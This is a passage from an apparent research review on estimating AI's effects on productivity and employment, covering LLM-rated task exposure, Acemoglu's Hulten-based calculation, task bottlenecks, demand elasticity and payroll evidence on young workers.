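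Newer indices agree more closely on how jobs rank. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three recent models rate nearly 18,000 tasks under its own rubric. The scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with the human ratings that Eloundou and colleagues collected, and the three models' averages were 29, 30 and 34 out of 100.

Two models' ratings of job exposure can be highly correlated even when one model's are much higher. If one model rated three jobs at 10%, 15% and 20% and another rated them at 36%, 54% and 72%, the correlation would be perfect, yet the second model's ratings would be 3.6 times as high. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico found a 3.6-fold gap in exposure when they gave the Eloundou rubric to three newer models. In some comparisons, the models agreed on only 57% of tasks. Switching from one model's ratings to another's also changed the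 estimated effect on employment in US counties from a significant loss to a small, insignificant gain.

Usage indices have a different problem, because chatbot users aren't typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared eleven exposure measures with the distribution of US workers across 22 groups of occupations. None of the measures based on a company's user data had a correlation above 0.33 with that distribution. Reweighting users to resemble the workforce nearly halved the link between exposure and the slower job growth that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects to 2034.

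### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu took the ratings through most of the remaining steps. In Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which appeared in a journal issue in 2025, the outcome is total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. By a result known as Hulten's theorem, the gain is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there:

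gain = (tasks exposed × share worth automating) × (labour saving × labour's share of costs)

gain = (0.20 × 0.23) × (0.27 × 0.535) = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

So AI raises productivity by about 0.66% in total over ten years, or 0.064% a year.

The 20% comes from GPT-4's ratings. Acemoglu set a task to zero if AI could affect half of its activities or fewer, then weighted each occupation by its total wages. The 23% comes from a computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues, which estimated the share of visual tasks exposed to AI that a firm could profitably automate. Acemoglu applied it to every kind of task because he had no other estimate.

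Acemoglu's 27% saving in labour costs is the average of the results of two experiments. ChatGPT made the participants in Noy and Zhang's writing study 40% faster, and an AI assistant made customer service agents about 14% faster. Labour is only part of the cost of the affected work, so Acemoglu multiplied the saving by labour's share of that cost, 53.5%.

Changing the inputs within the range Acemoglu considered makes little difference to the estimated gain. Adding a third experiment, in which programmers worked 56% faster, raises it to 0.89%. Assuming that 30% of exposed tasks are worth automating raises it to about 0.9%. He thinks the experiments tested easy tasks. If 27% of exposed tasks are hard, and AI saves only about a quarter as much on those, the gain falls to 0.53%.

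He had other reasons to think 0.66% was too high. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. The prospects for automation also depend on local conditions. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model judge the same O\*NET tasks in 124 countries. The share of tasks it rated as economically credible to automate ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These are also ratings, but they predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores in most of the countries tested.

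Critics mostly think Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% is too low. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. He did leave out faster scientific progress, because he thought advances large enough to matter were unlikely within ten years. That judgment looks harder to defend now that AI has solved open problems in mathematics, although a proof doesn't raise productivity by itself.

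Other critics accept the formula but dispute the numbers. A personal blog, *AI Economics* (2026), compares the calculation with a higher estimate from Anthropic and attributes the entire gap to the saving per task. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling the saving from 27% to 54% would double the gain to about 1.3%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also keeps the framework and draws on the Eloundou ratings for the exposed share, but bases its cost savings on recent evidence from businesses that adopted generative AI.

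### Test results in the same formula

Test results can replace two of Acemoglu's inputs. The MIT survey gives a share of tasks, about 38% of all O\*NET tasks if the tasks it screened out count as failures. GDPval gives a saving, 15% for an expert who tries GPT-5 once and 39% with repeated tries. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
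|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 38% of tasks affected (usable without edits) | 1.3% |
| 31% of tasks affected (at least average-worker quality) | 1.0% |
| 17% of tasks affected (better than the average worker) | 0.6% |
| Labour saving of 15% (GDPval, one try) | 0.4% |
| Labour saving of 39% (GDPval, repeated tries) | 1.0% |
| Every exposed task worth automating | 2.9% |
| 38% of tasks affected, all worth automating | 5.5% |

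Changing the tested inputs at most doubles or halves the estimate. None of these tests measures the most important input, the share of tasks worth automating. That share depends on what firms pay to connect an AI to their records, how much they need to check its work and how quickly they reorganise. Acemoglu's figure for this share, 23%, came from computer vision, so it could be far off for text.

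The comparison is inexact because the 38% counts every task equally, while Acemoglu weighted tasks by wages. The 38% also averages in older models, so a current one would do better. Using Mertens and colleagues' projection for 2030 would raise the gain from 1.3% to about 1.9%. Even so, a tested share is easier to correct than a rated one, because researchers can run the same tasks on next year's model. Lund and colleagues note that forecasters still use the 2023 scores, although one broad index of AI capability has risen 26% since then.

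### Tasks that depend on one another

None of these productivity figures measures a change in the number of jobs. As Acemoglu points out, the experiments behind the 27% couldn't have measured one, because the researchers gave every participant a task and nobody could lose theirs.

If every unit of output requires all of a job's tasks, the tasks a machine can't do limit total output. A worker who hands a machine the tasks that take up half of the job's hours can produce at most twice as much, however fast the machine is. An employer who wants more than that needs more people to do the remaining tasks.

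In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan applies this idea to checking work. Gan separates execution (producing a first version) from evaluation (judging whether it is right). Suppose programs can check a fifth of all drafts and staff have time to check half of the rest, so the firm checks 60% of its drafts. If AI doubles the number of drafts, the same staff can check only a quarter of those that programs can't, and the share checked falls to 40%. The firm then has a reason to hire reviewers or let more mistakes through.

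The effect on employment also depends on a job's mix of tasks. In another of Gan's examples, people do all the execution now, and half of the evaluation work will always need a person. If AI then cuts the human execution work by 10%, a job that is 60% execution loses 7.5% of its labour and one that is 40% execution loses 5.7%.

Gupta and Kumar think such bottlenecks are disappearing. They argue that an AI agent can do a whole workflow, such as finding the case law, drafting a memo and checking its citations, so the software now handles the coordination that used to protect a paralegal's job. An employer might then keep one reviewer for fifty agents and abolish the role of bookkeeper. This is a serious objection to forecasts that assume AI takes over one task at a time.

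Their own forecast gives it little support, though. They project that 93.2% of 236 occupations will cross their threshold for moderate risk by 2030 in the region that adopts AI fastest. The scores come from assigned capability values, an assumed adoption curve and a keyword search. For example, "negotiate" in a task description lowers the score, but "consult with clients" doesn't. Judges rank among the most exposed occupations, which suggests that the method misses the legal authority their work requires. Direct tests of whole workflows would be better evidence. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on entire freelance projects, the best agent still failed more than half of them in November 2026.

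### Demand when prices fall

If a machine makes a product cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and making the extra units takes workers. Economists measure customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose AI takes over 75% of the hours in a job at no cost. Each unit of output now needs a quarter of the labour. If labour is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on, the price also falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of ε, customers buy 4^ε times as much, and the labour needed is

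employment after / employment before = 4^ε × (1/4) = 4^(ε−1)

Prices often fall by a smaller percentage than labour costs, because firms may keep some of the saving or labour may be only part of the cost. If firms keep half of the saving, or if labour is half of the cost, the price falls to 62.5% of what it was instead of 25%, and customers buy 1.6^ε times as much. The table shows employment as a multiple of its old level.

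| Price elasticity of demand | Price falls to 25% | Price falls to 62.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.51 |

The same machine can halve or double employment, depending on how much demand grows. With the smaller price cut, employment falls in every row, and keeping all the jobs would require a demand elasticity of almost 3. Growth in demand therefore does little to protect workers whose pay is a small part of the price.

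The example also assumes that wages don't change, that the elasticity holds for very large price cuts and that people could do the extra work as well as before. Demand can also grow elsewhere. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how customers who save money on one product spend it on others, and how new technology can create new occupations. They found no academic study that tries to predict those occupations systematically, so forecasts tend to count the losses more fully than the gains.

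Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance markets fell by 20% to 50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. Cheaper text evidently did not bring in enough new orders to make up for the work these freelancers lost.

### Young workers in the payroll data

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is too early to judge that forecast, but researchers have begun to look for signs of such losses.

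Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers was stable. Pay hardly changed. The job losses were in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

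In August 2026, the same researchers updated the study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026). Measured the same way at both dates, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The researchers found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

A gap of 19% compares employment in the exposed occupations with employment in the less exposed ones, so it is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The gap would be 19% if employment fell by 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. It would also be 19%, with no fall in employment, if the exposed occupations stayed the same size while the others grew by 23%.

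The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and part of it appeared before AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the estimates that allow for overall hiring at each firm became more sensitive to the choice of method after the team improved its data. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused these patterns.

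Gan summarises two studies with differing results. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at about 65 million US workers and identified firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at those firms was about 9% lower relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring. This design has the advantage of not depending on ratings of occupations, but early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. Lambert and Schindler found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. When they included both factors in their hiring analysis, the AI effect often became indistinguishable from zero, while the remote-work effect remained. Their finding conflicts with the payroll study's check on remote work, and nobody has yet reconciled the two.

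### Graduates in 2026

The US Census Bureau's working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares college majors by their exposure to AI. For new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment was 5 percentage points lower, and earnings were 13% lower, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such change in unemployment. In a national household survey, the rate among recent graduates did not jump in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed, but it still showed no significant increase for 2026. They found some link between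 unemployment and remote work across occupations.

Both results can be right. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop has lower earnings but isn't unemployed. The effect may also fall on too few graduates to show up in an average. If a tenth of graduates had the most exposed majors and their employment rate fell by 5 percentage points, the rate for all graduates would fall by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss.

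Evidence from outside the United States suggests smaller effects. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that a study of Denmark found economic effects of less than 1%. The data predate the strongest current models, and Danish firms may have responded more slowly than American ones.

### A trend that began before ChatGPT

A study that begins in 2022 can mistake an old trend for an effect of AI. Gan had language models score all 19,265 task statements in an O\*NET release for how much execution they involve. In a random sample of 200 statements, the models' scores correlated at 0.81 with the average ratings of four people who had not seen those scores.

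White-collar occupations that involve a lot of execution have grown more slowly than others in every period Gan examined since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. Most of the difference is between families of occupations, such as office support and management, and comparing occupations only within the same family shrinks the estimate by about 80%. Earlier software and changes in what firms produce could explain a trend like this without generative AI.

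Gan's results do not rule out an AI effect. When he used the Eloundou ratings instead, the link between exposure and slower growth was steeper in 2022–2025 than in 2019–2022, but the earlier period included the pandemic and the comparison cannot identify the cause. His data also cover total employment in each occupation, so the much larger number of older workers could hide a fall in hiring of 23-year-olds. He found no effect in a separate test of entry-level workers, but that test did not measure hiring, where the payroll study found most of the change.

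Gan's model suggests why the effect on experienced workers may come later. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it. If firms stop hiring juniors because AI can write the first draft, the supply of senior reviewers stays the same for years, then falls when the missing recruits would have been ready for promotion. Too little time has passed for anyone to test this.

### Whether tests predict employment better than ratings

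None of these studies compares how well tested success rates and exposure ratings predict changes in employment, and nobody appears to have done so. The closest evidence concerns ratings alone. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues checked exposure ratings against unemployment records from US states and found that no single rating predicted unemployment risk well. A combination of several explained 18 percentage points more of the variation than education, skills and region did. But the records covered 2010 to 2020, so they provide little evidence about chatbots.

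Dominski and Lee used a more current index, which Lund and colleagues also describe, updating the scores as models improved and matching them with US survey data from late 2022 to early 2025. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Because the scores are still assessments of task descriptions, this result shows the value of keeping ratings up to date but not the value of testing.

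Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. Their suite can generate test questions for all 1,016 O\*NET occupations at a tiny fraction of GDPval's cost, and its results predict models' GDPval scores by occupation better than general benchmarks do. They also had a language model play a worker and account for each step of a task, to estimate how much time AI could save. They estimated that AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations, although people rarely use Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. A simulated worker's account is still a model's opinion, though a more detailed one than a single score. The researchers compared their benchmarks with GDPval but not with payroll data.

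The MIT survey has enough ratings for 307 occupations, so researchers could compare its success rates with employment records. Raw success rates would probably predict job losses badly, because the survey tested only the written part of each job. A useful predictor would be the success rate multiplied by the share of working hours spent on the tested tasks.

The date of the test also matters. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Over roughly the same year, the employment gap for young workers in the payroll data widened from 15% to 19%. The two measure different work, but a forecaster who assumed that employment would change in proportion to test scores would have expected the gap to widen much more.
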